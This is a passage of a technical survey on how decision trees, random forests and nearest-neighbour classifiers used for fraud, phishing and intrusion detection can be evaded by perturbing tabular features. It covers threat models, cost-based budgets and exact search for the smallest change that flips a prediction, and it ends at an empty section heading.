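# How random forests, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers hold up when tabular features are perturbed

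## The three classifiers, and what it means to attack them

Banks, card networks and internet providers use classifiers to sort records into harmless and harmful ones. A classifier is a program that learns from past records whose true class is known. The records are tabular, meaning that each one is a row of fields, or features, such as an amount, a device type or a time of day. An evasion attack is a change to a record, made after the classifier is trained, that is meant to make the classifier assign the wrong class. Decision trees, random forests and k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifiers are three standard methods for tabular data, and an attacker who can alter a few fields can sometimes cause any of them to misclassify a record. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial classifiers, reports that card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024.

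Changing one field can be enough to evade a classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, a study from Sony, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) trained a fraud detector on 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 rejected ones as fraud. The detector gives each application a risk score between 0 and 1 and flags anything above 0.192. One application that deserved rejection scored 0.275. The attack changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, from a small positive balance to no account at all. The score fell to 0.127, and the application was accepted.

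The same team then tested a live fraud detection system, which they could not describe because of confidentiality. They used a surrogate model, a stand-in they had trained themselves, to prepare 44 disguised frauds, which they submitted to the live system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the undisguised originals and accepted six without a human check, a modest rate from a small sample. The team's method assumes that the attacker has the training data but does not know what kind of model the system runs.

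NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates evasion, which happens once a classifier is in use, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training. Only evasion is relevant here. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Let f be the classifier and x a record whose true class is y. An altered record x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and the size of the change, x′ − x, is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

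Research on images usually adds the condition that the altered input must keep its original meaning, as a picture of a cat does when a few pixels change. This condition is less clearly needed for tabular attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching a loan applicant from employed to unemployed changes one field but may also change the correct decision. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, drop the condition and count an altered record as a threat if it is possible, the attacker can afford it, and it gets the attacker what they want. That seems right for payment fraud, because a payment with a stolen card is still fraud whichever phone sends it.

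### How each classifier reaches a decision

A decision tree is a set of if-then-else rules. Each rule compares one feature with a threshold, for instance whether the amount exceeds 500 euros, and the outcome determines which rule applies next. After a few comparisons the record reaches a leaf, which holds a class or a probability of fraud based on the training records that ended up there. The training algorithm builds the tree from the top down. It searches for the feature and threshold that best separate the classes, splits the training records there, and repeats the search on each of the two groups.

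Each rule tests only one feature, so the records that reach a given leaf fill a rectangular region of feature space, called a leaf box. The tree gives the same output everywhere inside that box. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, part of the manual for a widely used Python library, describes a tree as a "piecewise constant approximation", and much of what follows about attacks depends on this structure.

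Single trees are unstable, meaning that a slightly different training set can produce quite a different tree. A random forest uses this instability by growing many trees and combining their predictions. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes two sources of randomness. Each tree trains on a fresh sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. The search for each split may also cover only a random subset of the features, commonly the square root of their number, or ten out of 100. The trees then make partly different mistakes, and some of these cancel out in the combined prediction.

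In the original random forest design, each tree casts one vote and the majority wins, which is called hard voting. The scikit-learn version averages the trees' probabilities instead. Suppose three trees give a transaction fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, hard voting classifies it as legitimate by two votes to one, while averaging gives 0.57 and classifies it as fraud. Under hard voting, an attacker has to flip enough trees to give "legitimate" the majority; if three trees vote two to one for fraud, flipping one is enough. Under averaging, lowering the fraud probabilities of several trees may be enough, even if none of them flips. The two rules give the same result if every leaf contains training records of only one class, because each tree then outputs 0 or 1.

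Much of the published evidence concerns gradient-boosted ensembles, which are closely related to random forests. The best-known version is XGBoost, which Cartella and colleagues used for their loan detector. Boosting grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. The trees are still made of leaf boxes, so much of what holds for boosted trees also holds for forests, though the numbers may differ.

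A kNN classifier stores the training data rather than learning rules from it. To classify a new record, it finds the k closest stored records and returns their most common class. By default, scikit-learn sets k to 5 and counts each neighbour equally, but the user can instead weight each neighbour by the inverse of its distance, so that closer ones count for more. With k = 1, the classifier divides feature space into Voronoi cells. Each cell is the region closer to one training record than to any other, and every point in it takes that record's class.

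Because kNN depends on distance, it also depends on units. Recording an amount in cents rather than euros makes differences in that amount a hundred times larger, which can outweigh every other feature. Practitioners therefore rescale the features before computing distances. Trees do not need this, since a threshold depends only on whether a value lies above or below it. Rescaling complicates comparisons between the classifiers, because a budget of 0.1 on rescaled features may correspond to a trivial change in one field and an enormous change in another.

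### Measuring the size of a change

Three measures of an attack's size are in common use, and they can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. ℓ0 is the number of features that changed. ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the old record and the new one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature. An attack that raises one feature by 0.03 and lowers another by 0.04 has an ℓ0 size of 2, an ℓ2 size of 0.05 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.04.

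A credit card example in *Foe for Fraud* (2025) shows how much the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of a single perturbation can differ. To get one fraudulent transaction past a detector, the attack moved the time stamp and nine anonymised features by about 2.2 each, some up and some down. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size is 2.2, its ℓ2 size is about 7 and its ℓ0 size is 10. The time stamp's original value was 48,884, so a shift of 2.2 is negligible, while one of the anonymised features went from −0.77 to 1.43. An ℓ∞ budget treats these two very different changes as equal. The altered loan application, by contrast, has an ℓ0 size of 1.

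Even that 1 depends on whether we count fields or columns. Most software turns a categorical field into several columns, one per possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. Changing the account status therefore alters two columns, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Across these columns, ℓ0 is 2, ℓ2 is about 1.41 and ℓ∞ is 1, whichever two values are involved. Kireev and colleagues object that such numbers don't measure how hard the change is to make. They give the example of a payment that appears to come from an iPhone instead of an Android phone, where the fraudster's cost of arranging the change is what matters.

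### Why trees and neighbours offer no slope to follow

Most of the well-known attacks on neural networks use gradients. The gradient of a score lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases slightly. If the entry for the rescaled amount is −0.8, raising that amount by 0.01 lowers the fraud score by about 0.008. An attacker who has the gradient knows which way to change all the features at once.

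The simplest such attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method. It computes the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is, and moves every feature by ε in whichever direction increases it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Each feature with a nonzero gradient entry moves by exactly ε, so the ℓ∞ size of the change is ε. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps of this kind and moves the record back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

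A decision tree gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. The tree's output is constant inside each leaf box, so the gradient is zero there, and at the edge of the box the output jumps and the gradient does not exist. A forest has more and smaller regions because the boxes of its trees overlap, but its output is still constant within each region. The output of kNN with equal votes is also flat except where the set of nearest neighbours changes. Distance weighting is a partial exception. When k is above 1 and the neighbours include both classes, the score varies smoothly, but its slope depends only on the current k neighbours. It therefore carries no information about the record just outside that group, which may be the one that would change the outcome of the vote.

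Zeng and colleagues do not count XGBoost's resistance to gradient attacks as evidence of robustness, because these attacks leave the records unchanged. The missing gradient also gives little protection, since an attacker can query the classifier repeatedly or use gradients from a surrogate model. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested XGBoost on N-BaIoT, a dataset of network traffic from internet-connected devices. With a budget of 0.5 per feature, an optimised attack achieved an evasion rate of 64.7%, compared with 26.1% for random noise of the same size. The attack could alter every feature, so the test measures a weakness of the model but does not show how many of the evading records could occur in real traffic.

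### Counting errors when fraud is rare

A binary classifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and the confusion matrix is the table that counts all four. By convention the minority class, fraud or intrusion, is the positive one. A true positive is a fraud that the classifier flags and a false negative is a fraud that it misses. A false positive is a legitimate record that it flags, and a true negative is a legitimate record that it passes. Cartella and colleagues report 82 true positives on their 300 test applications, together with the recall and precision, and from these the other three counts follow:

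| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Should be rejected | 82 true positives | 8 false negatives |
| Should be accepted | 111 false positives | 99 true negatives |

Four summary measures come out of the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all records that the classifier gets right: (82 + 99) / 300, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged records that really are positive: 82 / 193, or 42.5%.
- Recall is the share of positive records that the classifier flags: 82 / 90, or 91%.
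- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.58. It is low whenever either of the two is low.

A rule that accepted every application would be right 210 times out of 300, an accuracy of 70%. That is ten points higher than the detector's, yet the rule would catch no fraud. Accuracy is even more misleading when fraud is rarer. In one public card dataset that Zeng and colleagues use, 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, so a rule that passed every transaction would be 99.83% accurate.

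The balance between precision and recall depends on the operating threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a record. On a separate validation set, the loan detector at first had 75.7% accuracy, 66.6% precision and only 38.1% recall. Cartella and colleagues then chose a threshold of 0.192 by maximising F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight. Recall rose to 95.2%, but precision fell to 42.6% and accuracy, the measure most people would look at first, fell to 60.0%.

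Accuracy can also obscure the effect of an attack. *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024) tested all three classifiers on 23,472 cryptocurrency transactions, 7,483 of them phishing. After the experimenters added a fixed percentage to every transaction's value, the random forest flagged only 119 transactions, so its recall on phishing was below 2%, although its accuracy was still 69%.

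### A two-feature example

The attacks are easier to follow on a made-up dataset small enough to check by hand. It has two features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and eight training records, two fraudulent and six legitimate. The attacker wants to disguise a fraud at x = (0.75, 0.80).

| Training record | Class | Straight-line distance from x |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.70) | fraud | 0.112 |
| (0.70, 0.90) | fraud | 0.112 |
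| (0.50, 0.60) | legitimate | 0.320 |
| (0.60, 0.40) | legitimate | 0.427 |
| (0.30, 0.80) | legitimate | 0.450 |
| (0.10, 0.60) | legitimate | 0.680 |
| (0.40, 0.20) | legitimate | 0.695 |
| (0.20, 0.30) | legitimate | 0.743 |

The single tree has one split and flags a record as fraud when feature 1 exceeds 0.65. This threshold is midway between the highest legitimate value of feature 1 (0.60) and the lowest fraudulent value (0.70), so it separates the training data perfectly. For x, feature 1 is 0.75, so the tree classifies x as fraud.

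The forest has three trees of one split each. Tree A has the same rule as the single tree. Tree B comes from a resample that missed (0.30, 0.80), and only feature 2 was available at its split. Without that record, the highest legitimate value of feature 2 is 0.60 and the lowest fraudulent value is 0.70, so tree B flags fraud when feature 2 exceeds 0.65. Tree C comes from a resample that missed (0.60, 0.40), which leaves a wider gap in feature 1, from 0.50 to 0.70, and puts the threshold at 0.60. Tree B misclassifies (0.30, 0.80), but the other two trees outvote it, so the forest classifies all eight training records correctly. All three trees flag x. Each leaf is pure in the sample that produced it, so the averaged probability of fraud for x is 1.00, and hard voting gives the same answer.

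With k = 1, the two frauds tie as the nearest record to x, so kNN classifies x as fraud whichever one it uses. With k = 3, the legitimate record at (0.50, 0.60) joins them and fraud wins by two votes to one. The default of k = 5 would miss x, because the next two neighbours are also legitimate and the vote is three to two against fraud. An equal vote among five neighbours can never flag fraud here, since the training data contain only two frauds. Weighting the five votes by inverse distance would classify x as fraud, with a combined weight of 17.9 for the frauds against 7.7 for the three legitimate neighbours. The example uses equal votes with k = 1 and k = 3, both of which classify x as fraud before the attack, as do the tree and the forest.

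## Deciding which features an attacker can change, and by how much

Testing a classifier against evasion requires a threat model, a statement of which features the attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. In the two-feature example, both features can take any value between 0 and 1, but a real payment record mixes values that the fraudster enters, values that the bank looks up and values that software computes from the rest. A test that treats these alike can make a classifier look weak against attacks that nobody could carry out. It can also miss attacks that are easy in practice, if they involve changes that the test measures as large.

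### Which features can move, and in which direction

A mutable feature is one that the attacker can change in the real world. In finance, this mostly depends on who supplies the value. Zeng and colleagues assume that an attacker can influence transaction details and self-reported fields, but not credit-bureau records, the platform's own risk scores or the account's history. For network traffic, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) gives the attacker direct control over the packets, bytes and duration on the sending side, and none over what the remote host determines. The attacker can shift statistics computed over many connections only indirectly, by repeating some behaviour.

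The list of features an attacker can change can also be too short. Dyrmishi and colleagues found five studies that let the attacker alter only features with little effect on how the malicious traffic works. This restriction keeps the altered records realistic, but the studies may miss attacks that a determined intruder would find.

A tester can measure how much the choice of mutable features matters by blanking out all of them and retraining. The resulting classifier is immune to the assumed attacker but loses some accuracy. Kireev and colleagues did this on three datasets. Accuracy barely changed for Twitter bots (77.5% to 77.3%) and fell from 75.5% to 68.5% for online payments, where they treated three fields as mutable. For home loans, where they treated 28 of 33 features as mutable, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing.

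In some public datasets, outsiders cannot tell which features an attacker can change. Nearly all the features in the card dataset with 0.17% fraud are anonymised mixtures of the original fields, so Zeng and colleagues use it only as a control, with no real-world constraints. The credit card attack described earlier moved nine anonymised features by about 2.2 each, and it is likewise impossible to tell what a fraudster would have to do to achieve that.

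The test's designer also has to decide whether an attacker can raise each feature, lower it, or both. An attacker can wait for an account to get older but can't make it younger. A fraudster can lower the amount of a payment, but then steals less. A test that ignores direction will count some impossible changes as successful attacks and give equal weight to increases and decreases, even when one is harder or less profitable for the attacker.

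### What ε permits depends on the scale

A perturbation budget of 0.1 has no meaning until someone says 0.1 of what. Suppose that a bank has 1,000 payments between €1 and €1,000, with a mean of €90 and a standard deviation of €100. Three ways of rescaling the amount are common, and each converts ε into euros differently:

- Min-max scaling maps the smallest amount to 0 and the largest to 1, so the permitted step is ε × (maximum − minimum).
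- Standardising, which produces z-scores, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the step is ε × (standard deviation).
- Log-standardising takes the logarithm first. The step then multiplies or divides the amount by e^(ε × s), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms, here 0.9.

The table shows how much a €500 payment can change when ε = 0.1, before and after a single €25,000 payment is added to the data.

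| Scaling | Original 1,000 payments | With the €25,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | up or down €100 | up €2,500, or down to the €1 minimum |
| z-score | up or down €10 | up or down €79 |
| Log, then z-score | up €47 or down €43 | up €48 or down €44 |

Adding one outlier multiplies the min-max budget by 25 and the z-score budget by about eight, but hardly affects the logarithmic one. After min-max scaling with the outlier, the original 1,000 payments all lie between 0 and 0.04, so a step of 0.1 is larger than their entire range. The logarithmic step also grows with the amount, so a €5 payment can change by 47 cents, whereas a z-score step of €10 could make it negative.

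Rescaling the features need not change a tree's predictions, but it does change how far an attacker is allowed to move them, so the same tree can pass a robustness test under one scaling and fail it under another. With kNN, rescaling changes both this limit and the classifier itself.

Larger budgets widen the differences. At ε = 0.5, a log-standardised amount of €500 can rise to €784. The 64.7% evasion rate against XGBoost on device traffic, described earlier, also came from a standardised budget of 0.5. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* says this budget may be unrealistic for some network features.

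The practice of using a single ε for all features comes from research on images, where it makes more sense because every pixel has the same range, commonly 0 to 255, and the same kind of meaning. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the columns of a table differ in both range and type, and that the same change has more effect on a feature whose values lie close together. Standardising corrects for the spread, but some features are still harder to change than others. An attacker may have to wait a year to change account age by one standard deviation, but can change the amount by one standard deviation with a few keystrokes.

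*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bounded attacks, which do as much damage as they can within a fixed budget ε, from unbounded attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error. Unbounded attacks have no fixed budget, but which change is smallest still depends on the features' units.

### Categories do not fit inside a distance

Any change to a one-hot field, which is stored as one column per category, has an ℓ∞ size of 1, as with the loan applicant's account status. Zeng and colleagues' default ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore rules out a switch from Android to iPhone. A budget of 1 would allow the switch, but it would also let every standardised number move by a full standard deviation, so no single ℓ∞ budget allows a change of device and nothing else.

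An attack that treats categories as continuous numbers produces fractions, such as 0.9 Android and 0.1 iPhone. A tree usually splits these columns at 0.5, so it handles 0.9 like 1 and 0.1 like 0, and it looks robust for a reason unrelated to fraud. The fractions do affect a kNN classifier, because they change the distances to the stored records.

Label encoding, which replaces each category with a number, creates a different error. If Android is 0, iPhone is 1, Windows is 2 and Mac is 3, then a switch from Android to Mac counts as three times as large as a switch from Android to iPhone, even though an attacker may be able to fake either with the same software. Listing the devices in a different order would change these distances. A tree might also split at 1.5, and an attack could then cross the split with a device type of 1.6, which matches no real device. In their 2024 experiments, He and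 colleagues avoid label encoding because the invented order distorts distances.

One remedy is to measure changes to numeric and categorical features separately. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) uses straight-line distance for numeric features and counts differing positions for categorical ones. Its limit on a plausible change allows two positions per categorical feature and adds the absolute median of each numeric feature. This handles the categories well, but the numeric part still depends on scale. If the medians come from standardised data, a symmetric feature has a median near zero and adds almost nothing to the limit.

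### Keeping the altered record consistent

Some rules apply to a single field. A count of packets must be a whole number, an amount must be positive, and a one-hot field must have exactly one active column. Silva and colleagues enforce these rules by rounding numbers where necessary and keeping only the column with the highest value in each categorical field. These corrections must come before the final prediction, because rounding can undo the evasion.

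Other rules tie fields together. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, give the example of body mass index, which must change whenever height or weight does. Network records contain many such relationships. A connection that sends ten packets totalling 6,000 bytes in two seconds has a mean packet size of 600 bytes and a rate of 3,000 bytes per second. If the attacker sends two more packets of 1,500 bytes each in the same two seconds, the count becomes 12, the total 9,000, the mean 750 and the rate 4,500, and the maximum packet size must be at least 1,500. In any connection, the mean packet size must also lie between the minimum and the maximum. An attack that edits columns independently could raise the rate to 4,500 but leave the total at 6,000 and the duration at two seconds, which no real connection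 could produce.

The result of a test depends heavily on when it applies these rules. It can run an unconstrained attack and discard the invalid results, or repair the record at every step so that the search only proposes valid changes. Zeng and colleagues compared the two on Lending Club loans, where the monthly instalment must follow from the amount, interest rate and term, and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total. Filtering afterwards left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the prediction. Repairing during the attack, with the immutable fields locked, produced 2,832.3 under the same budget. Filtering alone would have made the classifier look safe, because changes that ignore the instalment formula almost never satisfy it by chance, and so nearly all of them were discarded.

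These were gradient attacks on a neural network, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere. On online payments, Zeng and colleagues found that repair increased the number of valid attacks, but locking the immutable fields then suppressed them, so the effects of the two restrictions should be reported separately. In some traffic data, the rules hardly matter. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) audited eight derived-feature formulas, and enforcing them changed a random forest's detection rate under one attack by only 0.1 points.

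### Budgets in money or effort

Kireev and colleagues limit the attacker by cost instead of distance. Each change to a feature has a price, and the attacker can turn a record x into any valid record x′ as long as the total cost, c(x, x′), is at most ε, a budget in money. For online payments, they price changing the device type at $0.10, the email domain at $0.20 and the card type at $20, which is roughly the black-market price of another card.

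At these prices, a $10 budget covers a new device and a new email address but not a new card, while $30 covers everything. The attack evaded detection for 45% of correctly classified transactions at $10 and 57% at $30, averaged over logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. Most of the evasions therefore came from changing the device and email address, which together cost 30 cents. Under an ℓ0 budget, changing the card would have counted the same as changing the email address.

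The cost of changing a feature can depend on the direction of the change and need not be proportional to its size. Kireev and colleagues model a credit score with a maximum of 1.0, which an applicant can raise by paying to share the account of someone with a perfect record. Each such arrangement halves the gap to 1.0, so moving from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as moving from 0.9 to 0.95, even though the first change is five times as large.

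Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on how much the attacker gains. Spending $20.30 on all three changes makes sense for a $200 fraud but loses money on a $15 one. Kireev and colleagues therefore also let the budget vary with the value of each payment, so that the test focuses on profitable attacks.

The obvious weakness is that the prices are guesses and will become outdated. Kireev and colleagues argue that the defender needs only a lower bound, because a classifier that withstands an attacker at low prices also withstands one who has to pay more. That argument is fair as long as the bound is low enough. Kireev and colleagues chose features without mutual dependencies, so their prices do not replace the consistency rules. Cost-aware training methods for trees often set a separate limit for each feature instead, which they criticise for ignoring the attacker's total cost.

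### When every model has the same cheap way out

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) uses costs to compare four kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a random forest and two versions of boosted trees. The data describe 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites, using 30 features. Each feature takes the value −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate), and the attacker can only raise it, which corresponds to removing signs of phishing.

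The scale measures the time and effort, not the money, that a phishing operator needs to change a feature. One unit is a change the operator can make within a day, and four units are a change that takes weeks. The scale reflects how short phishing campaigns are. An earlier study put their median duration at under 21 hours.

| Kind of feature | Examples | One step up | From −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
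| Surface | links, web forms, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | length of domain registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | age of the domain, web traffic | 4 | 8 |

For each of 300 phishing sites that all four models detected, Allagan and colleagues searched the possible edits in order of total cost until the prediction changed. This gives the exact minimal evasion cost, up to a limit of 18 units. The models were between 92.7% and 96.5% accurate on unaltered sites, but the median minimal evasion cost was 2 units for all four, and nearly every site could evade detection at a cost of 4 units or less. The three most frequently edited features accounted for 84% of all edits against the random forest and between 82% and 96% against the other models. For one of the boosted models, these were surface features: the links on the page, the certificate and the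 handling of web forms.

Allagan and colleagues explain the shared result with a short proposition. If a share α of the detected sites can evade detection through a single edit at the lowest available cost, then at least that share has a minimal evasion cost no higher than that lowest cost. This holds for any classifier, including kNN, but it nearly restates its premise. The measurements are more informative. About 31% of sites evaded detection at a cost of 1 unit and most of the rest needed only 2, but nobody measured α for kNN.

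The median of 2 also depends partly on the cost assigned to each change. When the experimenters doubled the cost of surface changes, the median for a boosted model doubled to 4. Equal medians can also hide differences, because the costs are small whole numbers. For example, the most resistant quarter of sites cost at least 3 units to disguise from the random forest, compared with 2 for logistic regression.

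If the same low-cost change evades every model, replacing one model with another makes the typical site little harder to disguise. The defender has to remove that option or raise its cost. In one experiment, Allagan and colleagues kept only eight features, mostly about infrastructure but including the certificate. The median cost stayed at 2, and almost every attack began by changing the certificate, which an operator can obtain for free. Some sites became impossible to disguise within the limit only after the researchers also ruled out making infrastructure features look fully legitimate. The share was 18% for the random forest and zero for logistic regression. With those eight features, the forest's accuracy on unaltered sites was 90.0%, down from 95.0% with all thirty.

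This result may not hold for all tabular data. On online payments, Kireev and colleagues found that attacks succeeded at least 50 percentage points less often against logistic regression than against a neural network, although the logistic regression was only 62% accurate before any attack. The phishing dataset is also old, and its hand-made features omit signals that modern detectors use. On other datasets, testers should still check how many detected frauds can escape through one easy change before comparing classifiers, because comparing medians will be uninformative if most of the frauds can.

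### Changing the row and changing the real thing

All of these tests are feature-space attacks, which change the row of numbers directly. A real attacker changes a website, a payment or a stream of packets, and software then computes the row from it. There may be no real object that would produce the row a feature-space attack creates. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection* recomputes derived fields after each change but still calls its attack a feature-space stress test, which is a suitably modest description of such an experiment.

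Checks outside the classifier can also stop an attack that would fool the classifier itself. A loan applicant can overstate their income, for example, but the lender may ask for a payslip. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) restricts its attacks to mutable features, but acknowledges that they do not fully represent feasibility or the verification that institutions carry out. A test limited to ordinary edits can also underestimate the attacker. Allagan and colleagues note that an attacker might exploit the program that computes the features, so that it produces harmless-looking values for a page that stays the same for its victims.

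Published attacks vary in how well they respect such constraints. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 considered whether the altered records were feasible. Valid types and ranges were considered in 38, mutability in 33 and relationships between features in 28, but only 13 studies covered all three. Some used generative models to learn the relationships from data, but in one test cited by the review, up to 99% of generated records broke the rules. ℓp distances were an attack objective in 34 studies. The review included only papers that proposed a new attack, so its counts leave out robustness tests that reuse existing methods. It also excluded attacks that change the real object before its features are extracted.

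### A threat model for one fraud detector

The following statement applies to a hypothetical detector of fraudulent online card payments. The prices for device, email and card come from Kireev and colleagues. The other entries are assumptions that a bank would replace with its own.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Classifier | A random forest with an operating threshold fixed on clean data |
| Attacker's aim | A fraudulent payment that scores at or below the threshold |
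| Attacker's knowledge | The list of features, and whether each attempted payment goes through |
| Device type | Any valid type, for $0.10 |
| Email domain | Any valid domain, for $0.20 |
| Card | Another stolen card, for $20, with whatever type and spending history it has |
| Amount | Downwards only, in whole cents and above zero; each dollar given up costs $1 |
| Immutable features | Account history and the bank's own risk scores |
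| Consistency rules | One active column per category; the ratio of the amount to the card's average payment recomputed after every change |
| Budget | $25 in total per payment, with no separate limit on distance |

A fraudulent payment of $400 on a card whose average payment is $50 has a ratio of 8. With a budget of $25, the attacker can change the device and email address for $0.30 and take up to $24.70 off the amount, which lowers the ratio to about 7.5. Alternatively, the attacker can spend $20.30 on a new card, device and email address, which leaves $4.70 for reducing the amount. The ratio then depends on the new card's history, which the attacker cannot edit.

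## Finding the smallest change that fools a decision tree or a random forest

Given a threat model, a tester can look for the minimal adversarial perturbation, which is the smallest change to a record that alters its predicted class. For a single decision tree, a short calculation finds it exactly. For a random forest, the time for an exact search can grow exponentially with the size of the forest, so testers also use faster methods that give only an upper or a lower bound on the minimum size of the change. For example, a successful attack of size 0.20 shows that the minimum is at most 0.20, while a proof that no change up to 0.10 works shows that it is more than 0.10.

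### One tree: measuring the distance to each leaf box

A tree gives the same output everywhere inside a leaf box, so the attacker only has to move the record into a box of another class. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, turn this into an exact algorithm:

1. List the leaf boxes. The root's box is the whole feature space, and each rule on the way down cuts it along one feature.
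2. Discard the boxes whose class the record already has.
3. Compute the distance from the record to each remaining box.
4. Take the smallest distance.

A box is an interval for each feature t, running from a lower edge l to an upper edge r. The change that feature t needs, δ_t, is:

- 0 if x_t is already inside the interval
- x_t − r if x_t is above it
- l − x_t if x_t is below it

The distance to the box is the combined size of these changes, measured in ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ0 as before. Rules usually send a record left when its feature value is at most the threshold, so a box includes its upper edge but not its lower one. A value that has to decrease can therefore stop at the threshold, but one that has to increase must go slightly past it.

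In the two-feature example, the tree flags x = (0.75, 0.80) because feature 1 exceeds 0.65. The only box labelled legitimate contains every point with feature 1 at or below 0.65, so lowering feature 1 by 0.10 is enough. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances are therefore 0.10, and the ℓ0 distance is 1. Changing feature 2 alone never works because the tree does not test it.

In larger trees, which box is nearest can depend on the distance measure. Suppose reaching one box takes a change of 0.20 in a single feature, and reaching another takes a change of 0.12 in each of two features. The second box is nearer in ℓ∞ (0.12 against 0.20) and in ℓ2 (0.17 against 0.20), but the first is nearer in ℓ0 (one changed feature against two).

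With n nodes and d features, the calculation takes time proportional to n × d. For ℓ∞, Chen and colleagues reduce this to time proportional to n by updating the distance on the way down the tree, since each rule changes only one interval.

The tester can easily apply the threat model by discarding every box that would require an immutable feature to change or a feature to move in a forbidden direction. If no box remains, the record has a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction. In the example, an attacker who controls only feature 2 cannot fool the tree with any budget. Consistency rules need more care, because the nearest point of a box may break them. For instance, a payment that no longer comes from an Android phone must come from another device, and switching on that device's column may send the record to a different leaf.

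### A forest: enough trees must flip together

To fool a forest, one altered record has to change the output of enough trees at the same time. That record lies in one leaf box of every tree, so the chosen boxes must all have a point in common. In the example, tree A flags fraud when feature 1 exceeds 0.65, tree B when feature 2 exceeds 0.65 and tree C when feature 1 exceeds 0.60. These thresholds divide feature space into six regions:

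| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Votes for fraud | ℓ∞ from x | ℓ2 from x | ℓ0 from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.65 | above 0.65 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| above 0.60, up to 0.65 | above 0.65 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| above 0.65 | up to 0.65 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| up to 0.60 | above 0.65 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| above 0.60, up to 0.65 | up to 0.65 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 2 |
| up to 0.60 | up to 0.65 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2 |

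Three trees with two leaves each have eight combinations of leaves, but two of these are impossible because no value of feature 1 is both above 0.65 and at most 0.60. The attacker must flip two of the three votes. The smallest change that does this is a change of 0.15 to feature 1 alone, which flips trees A and C. The change of 0.10 that fooled the single tree flips only tree A. Changing feature 2 alone still never works, because it affects only one vote.

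The changes an attacker needs to make also depend on the bank's cut-off. If one of the three trees still votes fraud, the averaged score is 0.33, which is below a cut-off of 0.5. If the bank lowered its cut-off to 0.3, the attacker would have to flip all three trees. The ℓ∞ size of the change would stay at 0.15, but both features would have to change. The lower cut-off would also produce more false positives.

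### Why exact search can take so long

A forest of 100 trees with 256 leaves each has 256^100 combinations of leaves, or about 10^241. Many are impossible, but no known method always finds the best of the rest quickly. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) show why in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into trees. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has a form such as "a or not b or c".

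In the translation, each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and each clause becomes a small tree. The example clause is false only when a is false, b is true and c is false, and that combination leads to its own leaf. With 13 clauses, that leaf has the value −13 and the tree's other leaves have the value 1. The sum over all 13 trees is positive only if every clause is true, so a fast way to find an input with a positive sum would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem is therefore NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but every known algorithm takes more than polynomial time on some cases.

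Boosted trees use leaf values like −13, but the problem is no easier for forests that vote by majority. If each of the 13 trees votes yes when its clause holds, and 12 added trees always vote no, the majority is yes only if all 13 clauses hold.

Some forests are easy to search even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Chen and colleagues show that, for K trees with at most n leaves each and data with d features, the exact search needs at most about n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller. With two or three features, the second bound is manageable. With 30 features and the forest of 100 trees above, it is about 10^141, so the guarantee is useless, although the search may still finish quickly in practice.

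### The exact attack as a mixed-integer program

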